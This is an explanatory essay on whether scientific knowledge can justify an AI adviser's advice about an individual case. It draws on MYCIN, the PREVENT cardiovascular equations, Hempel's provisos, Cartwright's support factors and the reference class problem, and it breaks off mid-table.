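# Can scientific expertise justify an AI system's advice about a particular case?

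## The question and the argument behind it

Scientific knowledge is mostly general, such as what an antibiotic does to a species of bacterium or how often people with high blood pressure later have heart attacks. Advice is about a particular case, such as a patient, a defendant or a machine. Some of that advice now comes from AI advisers, meaning automated systems whose output someone uses as advice on a particular case. People disagree about what such a system needs, beyond sound general knowledge, before anyone is justified in acting on its advice. Some ask for case-specific assurance, which is an argument with evidence that the advice is sound for this case as well as on average. Others think a good record on earlier cases is enough.

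### MYCIN and the cholera patient

John McCarthy's lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) gives an early example. McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, discussed MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on antibiotics for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. The physician answered questions about the patient's age, sex, symptoms, suspected bacteria and laboratory results, and MYCIN then recommended a course of drugs. If the physician entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then.

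The medical knowledge behind the recommendation was correct but incomplete. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Cholera* (2026) includes antibiotics in the treatment of severe cases. But severe cholera kills by dehydration, sometimes within hours, so the patient needs intravenous fluid immediately. In the lecture's *Common Sense Knowledge* section, McCarthy traced the difficulty to the fact that the damaged intestine keeps losing fluid while the antibiotic kills the bacteria. MYCIN could not infer this because it went straight from facts about the patient to a treatment, without predicting what would happen to the patient next. It could not hold information about illness or death, only about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments.

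Cholera was outside the field MYCIN's designers had in mind, so the example is partly one of misuse. The program did little to make this clear to its user. In the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* (June 1978), the opening text on the screen offers advice on "infectious disease therapy", a much wider field than meningitis and blood infections. MYCIN displayed "unrecognized response" when a physician typed in a bacterium missing from its list. The cholera bacterium was evidently on the list, and the physician got an ordinary-looking recommendation.

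McCarthy did not conclude that the program was useless. A physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea. In the discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the lecture, he said "the physician is supposed to supply the common sense", and left open whether MYCIN needed some as well.

### Three kinds of AI adviser

Programmers turned specialists' knowledge into several hundred or more rules for MYCIN. Each rule had a pattern to look for among the facts entered and an action to take when the pattern matched.

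Other advisers run on a statistical model. A model is a simplified description of how some quantities depend on others, exact enough to calculate with. A variable is a quantity or fact that the model has a place for and that differs from case to case, such as age or blood pressure. A typical risk model multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

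Here the x's are the patient's values and the b's are the weights. The model converts the score into a probability. A fact that is not among the x's cannot change that probability, however important the fact is.

The PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association published in 2023, are an adviser of this kind. They estimate a person's risk of heart and circulatory disease over ten or thirty years. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* lists the inputs to the basic version as age, two cholesterol measurements, blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes, smoking, and treatment with blood-pressure drugs or statins. Women and men have separate equations. The weight given to each input comes from a training population, the people whose records the developers used to fit the model. *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations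 in Primary Prevention* reports that PREVENT's training population was 3,281,919 adults aged 30 to 79 in 25 American datasets.

The newest kind of adviser is the language model, a program that generates text using patterns learned from very large amounts of writing. A doctor can describe a patient to it in ordinary sentences, without being limited to a fixed list of fields as in older systems. This also makes the model harder to inspect, because no list shows which facts its answer depends on, and it was trained on a mass of text rather than on data from a defined group of patients.

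Two measures of quality apply to all three kinds. One is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated tool gives 1,000 people a risk of 10%, about 100 of them will fall ill. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* shows the usual check. The researchers sorted people into tenths by predicted risk, then compared the average prediction in each tenth with the share of people who had a heart attack or other event.

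A track record is the measured rate at which a source has been right on earlier cases. MYCIN would have let the cholera patient die, but it had a good, though short, track record. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave the program and nine human prescribers the same ten difficult meningitis cases. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer. They judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for five Stanford faculty specialists. MYCIN's prescriptions also covered every treatable infection. However, ten cases are few, and "right" here means acceptable to other experts, who often disagreed among themselves.

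### The argument in four steps

Someone who acts on an AI adviser's output because the science behind it is good relies on an argument, usually without spelling it out:

1. The system embodies well-tested general knowledge.
2. That knowledge holds for this case.
3. The advice omits no relevant factor.
4. Therefore the system's advice on this case is justified.

A relevant factor is a fact about the case that would change the correct advice if someone took it into account. Most facts about a patient are not relevant in this sense, and even a medically informative one may not be. One patient in the MYCIN trial had purpura, a purple rash that pointed to a particular form of meningitis. Yu and colleagues note that MYCIN would have treated for that form even without the rash, because of the patient's age and spinal fluid results. Omitting the rash would therefore not have harmed the treatment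 advice.

A doctor can have good reason to follow advice that ends badly, so advice can be justified without being certain to turn out well. The argument also assumes that the facts entered are true, which is separate from whether they are complete.

Scientific testing supports premise 1 directly. Researchers can run a tool on people who had no part in its training and record what happens to them. The developers of PREVENT did this with a further 3,330,085 people. In *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on a sample chosen to represent the US population. They found moderate to strong calibration and discrimination (the ability to give higher scores to the people who later fall ill).

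Tests partly support Premise 2. They show that the knowledge holds for people like those tested, in similar settings, but someone still has to judge whether this patient is like them. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*, a commentary on the 2025 American blood-pressure guideline, describes good results for PREVENT across ethnic groups but still calls for local validation and individual interpretation, because accuracy may vary with population and setting. A further difficulty is that general laws usually carry a proviso, an unstated condition that no other relevant factor is at work.

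Tests of this kind give premise 3 almost no support. The cholera example does not show this clearly, because MYCIN was outside its field and premise 2 had already failed. A clearer example would involve a patient well within a tool's intended use.

### An invented patient

Ruth, an invented patient, is in her fifties and has no known heart disease. Her doctor enters her age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other details into a risk tool much like PREVENT, and the tool estimates that she has a 12% risk of heart disease over the next ten years. Ruth had radiotherapy to the chest for cancer as a child, which the tool does not record.

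The tool may be perfectly calibrated and still wrong for her. Suppose it gives 10,000 women a risk of 12%, and 1,200 of them develop heart disease within ten years. At that level the agreement is exact. Suppose also that 20 of the women had chest radiotherapy as children and that 6 of those 20 fall ill, which is 30%. The other 9,980 women account for the remaining 1,194 cases, a rate of 11.96%. A researcher checking the 12% group as a whole would see nothing amiss, and yet the figure for the 20 women is too low by 18 percentage points. (All these numbers are made up to show the arithmetic.)

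Something similar happens with real scores. McCracken, Condurache and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance of Cardiovascular Risk Scores in Cancer Survivors*, applied seven established scores to 31,534 people with a history of cancer and 126,136 without one, all from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They matched the two groups on age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and other ordinary risk factors. The groups' scores were nearly identical, but over ten years 11.5% of the cancer survivors had a heart or circulatory event, against 9.6% of the others.

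The size of the error depended heavily on the cancer. After prostate cancer, the rate of events did not differ significantly from the matched group's. After Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, even the best of the scores underestimated the risk by 9.4 percentage points, though this group had only 374 people. A likely explanation is that doctors often treat blood cancers with drugs and chest radiotherapy that can damage the heart, but McCracken and colleagues could not test this because they had no information on treatment.

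Other evidence connects the radiotherapy itself with heart disease. *Chest Radiotherapy Associated Cardiotoxicity* describes a study in which researchers scanned the hearts of 78 lymphoma survivors, typically 16 years after radiotherapy to the chest. At least one coronary artery had narrowed by half or more in 59% of them, compared with 36% of a matched group without radiotherapy. Most of these patients were treated as adults. For survivors of childhood cancer, *Risk Stratification for Cardiotoxicity in Childhood Cancer Survivors* reports a model whose calibration nobody had checked. Being male and having received a high radiation dose to the chest raised the model's predicted risk. By the age of 50, 2.3% of the low-risk group had coronary heart disease, compared with 19.9% of the high-risk group.

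So Ruth's 12% is probably too low, but it is hard to say by how much. That depends largely on her radiation dose and which parts of her heart received it. *Heart Substructure Radiation Dose and Cardiac Outcomes* (Atkins, Walls and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 25,481 childhood cancer survivors, about half of whom had radiotherapy, in which 4% developed coronary disease within 35 years of diagnosis. It also notes that PREVENT does not account for cancer treatment and so may underestimate risk.

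Her doctor might try to allow for this by changing the score at which treatment starts. Patel, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Traditional Cardiovascular Risk Scores and Objective Optimization in Cancer Survivors*, tried this with 429 American survivors who had PREVENT scores. They moved the cut-off from 7.5% to 11.92%, the value that best separated those who died of heart disease from those who did not. The share of the "low risk" group who died of heart disease rose from 2.8% to 4.1%. Some of that rise was expected, because a higher cut-off puts people with higher scores into the low-risk group, and there were only 26 such deaths in all. A lower cut-off would catch more survivors, but it would still put two women with the same score on the same side, whatever their medical histories.

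### Three ways to omit a relevant factor

The tool in Ruth's case has no input for radiotherapy, so her doctor may know all about hers and still be unable to enter it. This kind of omission is the easiest to find, because anyone can compare the tool's inputs with the patient's history. Sometimes another tool covers the missing factor. *Risk Prediction for Heart Failure in Patients with Cancer* mentions CHACS-CV, a score made for long-term survivors of childhood cancer.

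A factor may also go unreported. Even if the tool had a box for chest radiotherapy, Ruth's doctor could fill it in only if the records showed the treatment or Ruth mentioned it. *Primary Care Utilization and Cardiovascular Screening in Adult Survivors of Childhood Cancer* describes a group of adult survivors in which research records showed radiotherapy for 203 people, while their primary care doctors' records showed it for 103. Patients remember their radiotherapy more reliably. In *Awareness of diagnosis, treatment and risk of late effects in Chinese survivors of childhood cancer in Hong Kong*, 82.9% of the survivors and parents correctly recalled whether the treatment had included radiotherapy. But fewer than half recognised more than a quarter of the late effects for which they were at risk, and a patient who does not connect an old treatment with her heart has little reason to mention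 it.

McCarthy illustrated the convention that makes silence risky here with an order for a bird cage. The customer need not say that the bird can fly, but must mention it if the bird is a penguin, since the cage then doesn't need a roof. The builder takes silence to mean that nothing is unusual. An AI adviser in effect does the same when a box is left empty. The convention works only if the person supplying the facts knows which ones are unusual enough to matter.

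Finally, the system may receive the fact and not use it. Ahuja (2013), in the student essay *Man and Machine*, retells a story in which McCarthy told MYCIN that a patient was male and had undergone amniocentesis, a test on the fluid around an unborn child. The program accepted both facts. The story is second-hand and doesn't include the treatment MYCIN recommended, but it shows how a system can accept two facts without checking whether they are compatible. A language model could fail to use a fact in a more ordinary case. Ruth's doctor might paste in three pages of notes, with the radiotherapy in one line on the second page, and get back a fluent answer about her cholesterol. The doctor cannot tell from the answer alone whether the radiotherapy affected the advice.

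## Why a sound generalisation can fail in a single case

Ruth's risk tool is based on good science but omits a fact that matters to her. An argument by the philosopher Carl Hempel suggests that better science would not solve this, because no theory would be complete enough to tell her doctor which facts to look for. Hempel took his examples from physics, where theories are most exact.

### The premise a theory does not contain

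In *Provisoes*, Hempel (1988) describes someone breaking a bar magnet in two and hanging the pieces close together on long threads. Each piece is a magnet, so according to the theory of magnetism they should swing into a straight line. But a strong magnetic field from elsewhere could make them settle parallel to each other instead, and an air current could also keep them from lining up. The theory describes only the forces between magnets, so it can't be used to rule out an air current in the room.

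The prediction therefore needs a further premise, the proviso, that nothing else is affecting the two pieces. Hempel wrote the whole inference as:

(P · S₁ · T) → S₂

T is the theory, S₁ describes the situation at the start, P is the proviso and S₂ is the prediction. The dots mean "and". If P is false, S₂ can be false even though T and S₁ are both true.

In the four-step argument about AI advisers, T corresponds to premise 1 (the general knowledge is sound) and the proviso P to premise 3 (the advice omits no relevant factor). S₁ is the information the doctor enters. Hempel points out that S₁ can be true in every detail without being "the whole truth about the relevant circumstances present". Ruth's doctor enters her age, blood pressure and cholesterol correctly, but P still fails because the advice omits a relevant factor.

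Using all the available information does not guarantee that the proviso is true either. Suppose the doctor reads all of Ruth's notes and they do not mention her radiotherapy. The doctor is not to blame, but the proviso may still be false, because it concerns what is actually at work in Ruth's body, whether or not anyone has recorded it. Scientists also cannot establish the proviso once for all patients, because each application of a theory has its own proviso, which must be true of the particular magnet in the room or the particular patient that day.

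Medical tools give probabilities, but these may not account for interference. The philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap had earlier suggested treating clauses such as "unless there are disturbing factors" as statements of probability. Hempel objected that the theory of magnetism includes no figure for how often air currents or stray fields interfere. He doubted that any scientific theory includes such figures without needing provisos of its own.

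A statistical tool like PREVENT is less vulnerable to omitted factors than the theory of magnetism. Its developers fitted it to the records of millions of people, some of whom must have had past radiotherapy or other conditions that the tool has no variable for, so its averages include the effects of those conditions. But the tool still needs a proviso about the population, because its averages carry over to another population only if the omitted factors are about as common there and do about as much harm.

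Scientists often learn that a proviso was false when a prediction fails. Astronomers could not explain the orbit of Uranus by the pull of the Sun and the known planets. They suspected that another planet was also pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Scientists don't always find the cause. Robert Millikan measured the electric charges on tiny oil drops and concluded that charge comes in multiples of a smallest unit, but Felix Ehrenhaft reported smaller charges. Millikan suggested that dust, evaporation or a weakening battery had disturbed Ehrenhaft's results. Ehrenhaft worked hard to exclude such causes and still measured smaller charges. Other scientists could not generally reproduce his results, and nobody ever fully explained them.

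Hempel added that scientists cannot routinely blame unspecified interference, because a theory protected this way would predict nothing. The same applies to a company that blames each failure of its tool on an unusual patient. Astronomers could keep observing Uranus after their first predictions failed, but there may be no chance to make a second prediction for a patient who has had the wrong treatment.

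### Are the laws themselves at fault?

Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, think that many philosophers inferred too much from Hempel. ("Ceteris paribus" means "other things being equal".) They distinguish the conditions for applying a law from qualifications without which the law would be false. On their reading, Newton's second law, which relates a body's acceleration to the total force on it, needs no such qualification. An astronomer who applies it to a planet must specify the forces on that planet, but this requirement is not a defect in the law.

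They contrast this with the claim that a product's price rises when demand rises and supply stays the same. A natural disaster, a panic, or sellers who haven't noticed the demand may prevent the rise, and it seems unlikely that anyone could list everything else that might. If economists add "unless something interferes", the claim risks meaning only that the price will either rise or not.

Earman and Roberts accept that sciences outside fundamental physics probably cannot find laws without exceptions. Their defence of physics is therefore little help to someone taking advice from a model of heart disease, but it does help explain why physicists can find such laws more easily. "Total force" includes every force, even one that nobody has thought of, so a physicist can state exactly what has to be true for a prediction to hold. As Hempel noted, someone calculating the total must still assume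 that no force was missed. Medicine has no single quantity that includes every influence on a patient's heart, so doctors have to ask about the influences one at a time.

### A banknote in a city square

Nancy Cartwright, another philosopher of science, doubts that even Newton's laws cover every motion. In *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws*, Cartwright (1994) uses Otto Neurath's example of a thousand-dollar bill that the wind sweeps across St Stephen's Square. A physicist has to predict where it will land. Mechanics has a model for gravity's pull on the bill but none for what the wind does.

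Cartwright argues that the evidence for mechanics comes from situations that physicists can model, and shows that the theory is true there. She would extend it to the wind once someone had a model that fitted the wind and predicted the bill's motion correctly. Many people would reply that the wind is made of particles, that each one exerts a force on the bill, and that the sum is merely too complicated to work out. Cartwright thinks this reply assumes what it is supposed to prove, which is that mechanics applies to the wind.

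A person can decide whether to rely on the physicist's answer without settling this dispute, because on either view the physicist has excellent general knowledge but no good grounds for naming a spot in the square. Cartwright holds that mechanics does not determine where the bill lands. Her opponents hold that it does, but even if they are right, nobody has the measurements or can do the calculation.

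More facts about the banknote would help. Cartwright expects that a specialist in fluid dynamics would first ask whether it was flat or folded, crisp or crumpled, and could offer a workable model based on the answers. But she doubts that the specialist would have enough of the right questions for most real cases. Aeroplanes also fly through moving air, but engineers build them to fit models that are already known to work. The banknote "comes as it comes", as a patient does, and may not fit any such model.

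### Causes that need support

Cartwright later applied similar ideas to social policy. In a chapter of the collection *Evidence*, Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie ask why a programme that worked in one place may fail in another. They argue that a cause seldom produces its effect alone and needs other conditions, called support factors. Striking a match, for example, produces a flame only if the match is dry and there is oxygen.

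Philosophers call such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Striking the match is insufficient to produce a flame, but it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are sufficient. That set is unnecessary, since a lighter would also have produced a flame.

Cartwright and Hardie express the idea in an equation, here with an ordinary equals sign:

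y(i) = a₁ + a₂y₀(i) + a₃b(i)x(i) + a₄z(i)

For an individual i, y is the outcome, y₀ is the starting level, x is the policy or treatment, b is the support factors, and z is the other causes. The a's are constants. Because b(i) multiplies x(i), changing x does nothing for an individual whose b is zero. A risk score that only adds up weighted variables cannot represent this unless its developers include a similar product.

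Cartwright and Hardie's main example is a pair of nutrition programmes. In Tamil Nadu, in southern India, infants' health improved when a programme taught their mothers about nutrition. In Bangladesh, teaching mothers had little effect. Families there may have lacked enough food, or the right food, for mothers to use what they learned, in which case a support factor was missing. Or the mother-in-law may have handed out the food, in which case teaching the mother could not have worked however much food there was. More food would solve only the first problem, since the second calls for teaching someone else.

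The rule "teach whoever controls the food" could describe both programmes, and it seems to have a good chance of working elsewhere. But researchers would not have drawn it from a trial in Tamil Nadu alone, because they also needed to know how households in Bangladesh work.

Other causes, the z in the equation, can also make a real effect useless. Cartwright and Hardie remark that improving a prisoner's health with a meal low in salt and fat is pointless if she will be executed the next morning. MYCIN's advice on cholera failed for the same reason.

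Cartwright's *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) gives two conditions for moving from "it worked there" to "it will work here". The policy must be able to play the same causal role in both places, and some individuals "here" must have the complete set of support factors. A government that wants to know whether the policy will do any good only needs to know that some people have all these factors, but a nurse advising one family needs to know whether that family does.

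### Ten points or nothing

An invented example shows how much an average can hide. Suppose that a drug lowers the ten-year risk of a heart attack from 30% to 20%, but only in people who have an enzyme that converts it into its active form. For everyone else the risk stays at 30%. In the trial population, 80% of people have the enzyme, so the average reduction is:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 percentage points

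In a second population only 20% have it:

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 percentage points

With 1,000 people in each arm, a trial in the first population would find about 300 heart attacks without the drug and 220 with it, an average reduction in risk of 8 percentage points. In the second population, the numbers would be about 300 and 280, a reduction of 2 points. Both trials could be flawless even though the drug does not lower any individual's risk by either amount.

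Suppose also that the drug's side effects make it worth taking only if it lowers the risk by at least 5 points. The enzyme is then a relevant factor.

| Who gets the advice | Average used | Advice | Share for whom the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial population | 8 points, from its own trial | Everyone should take it | 20% |
| Second population | 8 points, from the first trial | Everyone should take it | 80% |
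| Second population | 2 points, from its own trial | No one should take it | 20% |

Running a trial in the second population reduces the share of wrong advice from 80% to 20%. To get rid of the rest, doctors would have to test each patient for the enzyme.

The trial's average would also be 8 points if the drug lowered everyone's risk by 8 points, or if it lowered the risk by 10 points for 90% of people and raised it by 10 for the rest. Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by comparing people with and without the enzyme, but first they have to suspect that the enzyme matters and measure it.

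### Shields and fresh observations

Even if every prediction depends on a premise that the theory does not supply, many predictions succeed, often because engineers have made that premise true. Cartwright's examples include SQUIDs, extremely sensitive magnetic detectors that help to identify stroke patients. A hospital has to use them inside a small metal room that keeps out outside magnetism. A more familiar example is a battery, which is protected by its casing and is unlikely to work once something has pierced it.

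Physicists cannot always shut out every disturbance. Cartwright describes the Stanford Gravity Probe as a rare attempt to control the causes directly, and even there the physicists planned to roll the spacecraft so that the remaining disturbances would average out. Medical trials shut out some disturbances when they exclude people who have other serious illnesses, but a doctor in a clinic has to advise those people too. An AI that advises on a sealed, standard machine therefore starts with an advantage over one that advises on patients, at least while the machine stays sealed.

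Forecasters can't isolate the weather from influences their models leave out, so they take new measurements throughout the day and use them to correct the starting point of the next forecast. If something missing from the model has warmed the air, the thermometer readings include its effect, and the next forecast starts from the warmer temperature even if no one has identified the cause.

The method depends on learning the outcome soon and being able to forecast again. In *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?*, Northcott (2017) counts weather forecasting as an impressive success but lists the weather a month ahead among the things that are notoriously hard to predict. Intensive care is a little like weather forecasting, since staff can take new readings every hour and revise their view. Ruth's ten-year risk is different because the observation that corrects the estimate might be a heart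 attack.

### When more data helps

In *Big data and prediction* (2019), the philosopher of science Robert Northcott examined four things that people want to predict: elections, the weather, GDP (the size of a country's economy) and the results of interventions suggested by economic experiments. He found that big-data methods improved these predictions only to a limited extent or not at all, though he accepts that such methods are sometimes very useful. Hosni and Vulpiani, in *Forecasting in light of big data* (2018), also use the weather to argue that larger datasets do not generally give better predictions. They favour combining modelling and data in a way that suits the problem.

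In election forecasting, for example, more data has helped to reduce one kind of error. A small poll can give a misleading result by chance, and combining polls makes this less likely. Before the American presidential election of 2012, several forecasters combined many opinion polls. They named the correct winner in all 50 states and Washington DC, and came within a few tenths of a percentage point of Barack Obama's share of the national vote.

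Combining pieces of evidence does not remove a bias that they share. Northcott gives the example of a poll in which three-quarters of the interviewees are women. Suppose that 56% of women and 44% of men support a candidate, and that equal numbers of each will vote. The candidate's true support is 50%, but the poll will show about 53%. If the pollster interviews ten times as many people in the same proportions, the result will still be about 53%, and the pollster will be more confident in it.

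Polling companies correct for this by giving the men's answers more weight. To do so, they must know that sex matters to the vote and estimate how many men and women will turn out. They make similar choices about age, income, education and other characteristics. Northcott attributes the polling errors in the British elections of 2015 and 2017 to this kind of adjustment. He also reports that almost a quarter of late polls miss the result by more than their stated margin of error, whereas chance alone would cause 5% to do so.

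However, the success of the 2012 forecasts also counts against the idea that a good prediction needs a full list of causes. An election is a single event, and these forecasters did not try to model everything that influences a voter. They used polls taken shortly before the vote, when most influences, including ones no pollster had thought of, had already affected people's answers. Political scientists who instead start from general causes, such as economic growth, have good enough data for fewer than 20 elections. Their best models miss the governing party's vote share by an average of 2 to 3 points, and the most successful one includes a poll, the president's approval rating. Northcott concludes that it is sometimes better to aim for successful prediction first, even without an explanation.

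A scan of Ruth's coronary arteries might help her doctor in the way a late poll helps an election forecaster. It could show narrowing whatever the cause, even if nobody remembered the radiotherapy. Measuring close to the outcome reduces the need to know every cause, but someone must first have a reason to order the scan. Unlike errors about a single patient, errors about individual voters can cancel out in a national total, so a forecaster can get Obama's share almost exactly right without knowing how any particular person will vote.

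### A sepsis model in different hospitals

Researchers have directly tested whether medical AI advisers work outside the place where they were developed, a process called external validation. One of the best-documented examples is a model from Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records. It warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs and needs rapid treatment.

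The first version of the model used the same fixed weights everywhere. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that it performed poorly in independent evaluations. Wong and colleagues published a well-known evaluation in 2021. Such tests usually measure the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across external validations.

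Epic released a second version in November 2022, which trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That is much better, and local training may be part of the reason. But Epic also changed the type of model and based it on a newer definition of sepsis, and the two versions were tested in different studies, so we can't tell from these figures how much local training contributed.

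Performance still varied widely between institutions, and the newer version produced many alerts, a large share of them false. A good AUC does not prevent this. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model raises an alert for 40 of them and for 95 of the other 950. The model has found 80% of the sepsis cases and wrongly flagged only 10% of the other patients, but only 40 of its 135 alerts (about 30%) are correct. A nurse who receives an alert still has to find out whether that patient is one of the 40.

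### Schizophrenia treatment in different trials

Models might transfer more easily between clinical trials than between hospitals, because trials select and measure patients according to set rules. Chekroud (2018), in *Why Validation Matters*, tested this on five trials of antipsychotic drugs, covering 1,511 patients. All five had collected the same 125 facts about each patient at the start, including symptom scores and the results of blood and urine tests. The models predicted whether a patient's symptoms would fall by at least 25% within four weeks. Chekroud compared several ways of testing these predictions, both within and across trials.

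In a later study, published in *Science* in 2024, Chekroud and colleagues found that machine-learning models for clinical prediction failed to generalise across trial data. Petzschner, in *Practical challenges for precision medicine*, a commentary in the same journal, took these results as a reason to re-examine the problems facing precision medicine, which tries to fit treatment to the individual.

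Such failures may occur because the models omitted factors that differed between the trials. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, raised another possibility about a recent study that had attributed them to differences between trials. A model with too many variables for its number of patients picks up coincidences that do not recur in new patients. Chekroud's 2018 design illustrates the concern. The five trials averaged about 300 patients each, so a model trained on one of them would have had fewer than three patients for every variable. If this is the main problem, researchers can reduce it by using fewer variables or more patients, but neither change would bring in an omitted factor.

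Some models do transfer. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models trained on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 people in their first episode of psychosis. The researchers tested the models trained on each group on the other group. Predicted and actual symptom severity after three months correlated at 0.4 to 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models still worked with only eight or nine variables, which fits the suggestion that too many variables can keep a model from transferring.

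If the correlation is 0.5, the predictions account for a quarter of the variation between patients, and if it is 0.4, they account for about a sixth. When the models predicted whether a patient's symptoms would go into remission, their balanced accuracy in the other group was 63.5% to 65.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful evidence about groups, but the models would often be wrong about an individual patient. They also predict how patients do while taking a drug, which is different from the drug's effect, because a patient who improves might have improved without it.

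### Valid where it is used

Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, argue that researchers worry too much about whether a model works everywhere. They imagine that hospital A builds a system to identify patients at high risk of a contagious diarrhoeal infection. The system works well there, but hospital B adopts it and gets poor results because only hospital A has a policy to control antibiotic use. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for hospital A to stop using the system. If developers insist on a single model for every hospital, they may end up with one that is mediocre in many places.

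They ask instead for evidence that the system works on new patients where staff will use it, with continued monitoring afterwards. If hospital A drops its antibiotic policy, it should update the system. They also want staff to understand when and why a system works, and to check whether it reaches correct answers for the right reasons.

This is a persuasive reply to the failures of transfer. In the enzyme example, a local trial prevented most of the wrong advice in the second population. But when Futoma and colleagues ask whether a system will "be useful in this specific case", they mean a specific hospital or use of the system. Local testing does not show whether the system will be useful for a specific patient.

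Suppose an ambulance brings a patient from hospital B to hospital A after a week of antibiotics that hospital A's policy would not have allowed. The system has an excellent record at hospital A, but its success there depends on a condition she does not meet. If such transfers are rare, the hospital's monitoring will hardly register the error, just as checking the 12% group would not reveal the error in Ruth's score.

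Futoma and colleagues mention a worse version of this problem, in which acting on a model's prediction would make the prediction wrong. Among patients with pneumonia, those who also had asthma were less likely to die, because they received more intensive care. A model trained on their records could correctly predict a low risk for asthmatic patients at that hospital. But if a doctor gave one of them ordinary care because the predicted risk was low, the patient would lose the intensive care that had kept the risk low.

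A generalisation can also fail because of what a patient wants. Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment, so a model that predicts death there is partly predicting whether doctors and families will make that decision. Its prediction may be less accurate for a patient who wants treatment to continue, because it partly reflects decisions made about other patients.

Local results alone would not alert a doctor to any of this, but knowing why the system works might. A doctor who knows that the infection model depends on the hospital's antibiotic policy has a reason to ask the new patient where she was last week and what she was given. The doctor would have no particular reason to ask if all they knew was that the model had done well at hospital A for two years.

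## What a probability says about one individual

Ruth's risk tool gives her doctor a figure of 12%. *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* warns doctors against reading such a figure as a fact about the individual patient. In its example, a model gives a patient an 11% risk of heart disease within ten years. This means that about 11 of every 100 people with the same risk factors will develop the disease in that time, not that this patient has an 11% chance of developing it.

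A doctor who accepts the warning still has to advise Ruth, and so needs a reason to apply the group's figure to her. Belonging to the group isn't reason enough, because she also belongs to many other groups whose rates of heart disease differ.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of similar cases from which someone takes a probability for one case. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the English logician John Venn pointed out that any person has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. His example was the probability that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), would live to sixty-one. An insurer could look up the survival of Englishmen aged fifty or of people with consumption, and would get very different answers. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes a 1949 passage in which Hans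 Reichenbach called this ambiguity the problem of the reference class.

A class defined by everything we know about someone has too few members for us to measure a rate in it, as Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) explain in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. So whoever estimates the probability has to leave some facts out, and leaving out different facts generally gives different probabilities.

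Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His rule is hard to apply to Ruth. Researchers have millions of records of women with her age and blood pressure, and thousands of records of people who had radiotherapy as children. They have very few records of people in both groups, and the rule does not settle which of the two larger groups her doctor should use.

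Carl Hempel proposed a stricter rule in the 1960s. His example was a man with a streptococcal infection who takes penicillin. Most such patients recover, so he probably will too. But if his strain resists penicillin, he belongs to a narrower class in which most patients do not recover. Both rates are correct, and they support opposite predictions about the same man. Under Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity, the doctor should use the narrowest class defined by facts known to affect the recovery rate. The doctor can ignore facts that don't affect it, such as the day the man fell ill.

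The requirement covers only what is known, so a doctor who has no information about the strain satisfies it by using the general recovery rate. Meeting the requirement, like reading all of Ruth's notes, does not guarantee that the advice accounts for every relevant factor.

The philosopher Alan Hájek separated two versions of the reference class problem in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007). The metaphysical problem is which of the many probabilities is the true one. Hájek answered that probability is always conditional, so there is a probability of heart disease given one description of Ruth and another given a fuller description, but no single probability that is hers. The epistemological problem is which of these probabilities someone should act on, and Hájek conceded that this problem remains. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* goes further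 and argues that there is not really a reference class problem, because people construct probabilities with models. That may remove the philosophical puzzle, but a doctor with two models still has to decide which one to follow.

### A thousand people at 10%

An invented example shows why the decision matters. A tool gives 1,000 people a ten-year risk of 10%, and 100 of them fall ill. Researchers later discover a factor that nobody had recorded. Of the 200 people who had it, 60 fell ill, compared with 40 of the 800 who didn't. The table uses the 10% risk threshold at which doctors in England can offer a statin, according to Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*.

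| Group | People | Stated risk | Number who fall ill | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, factor unrecorded | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | Offer a statin |
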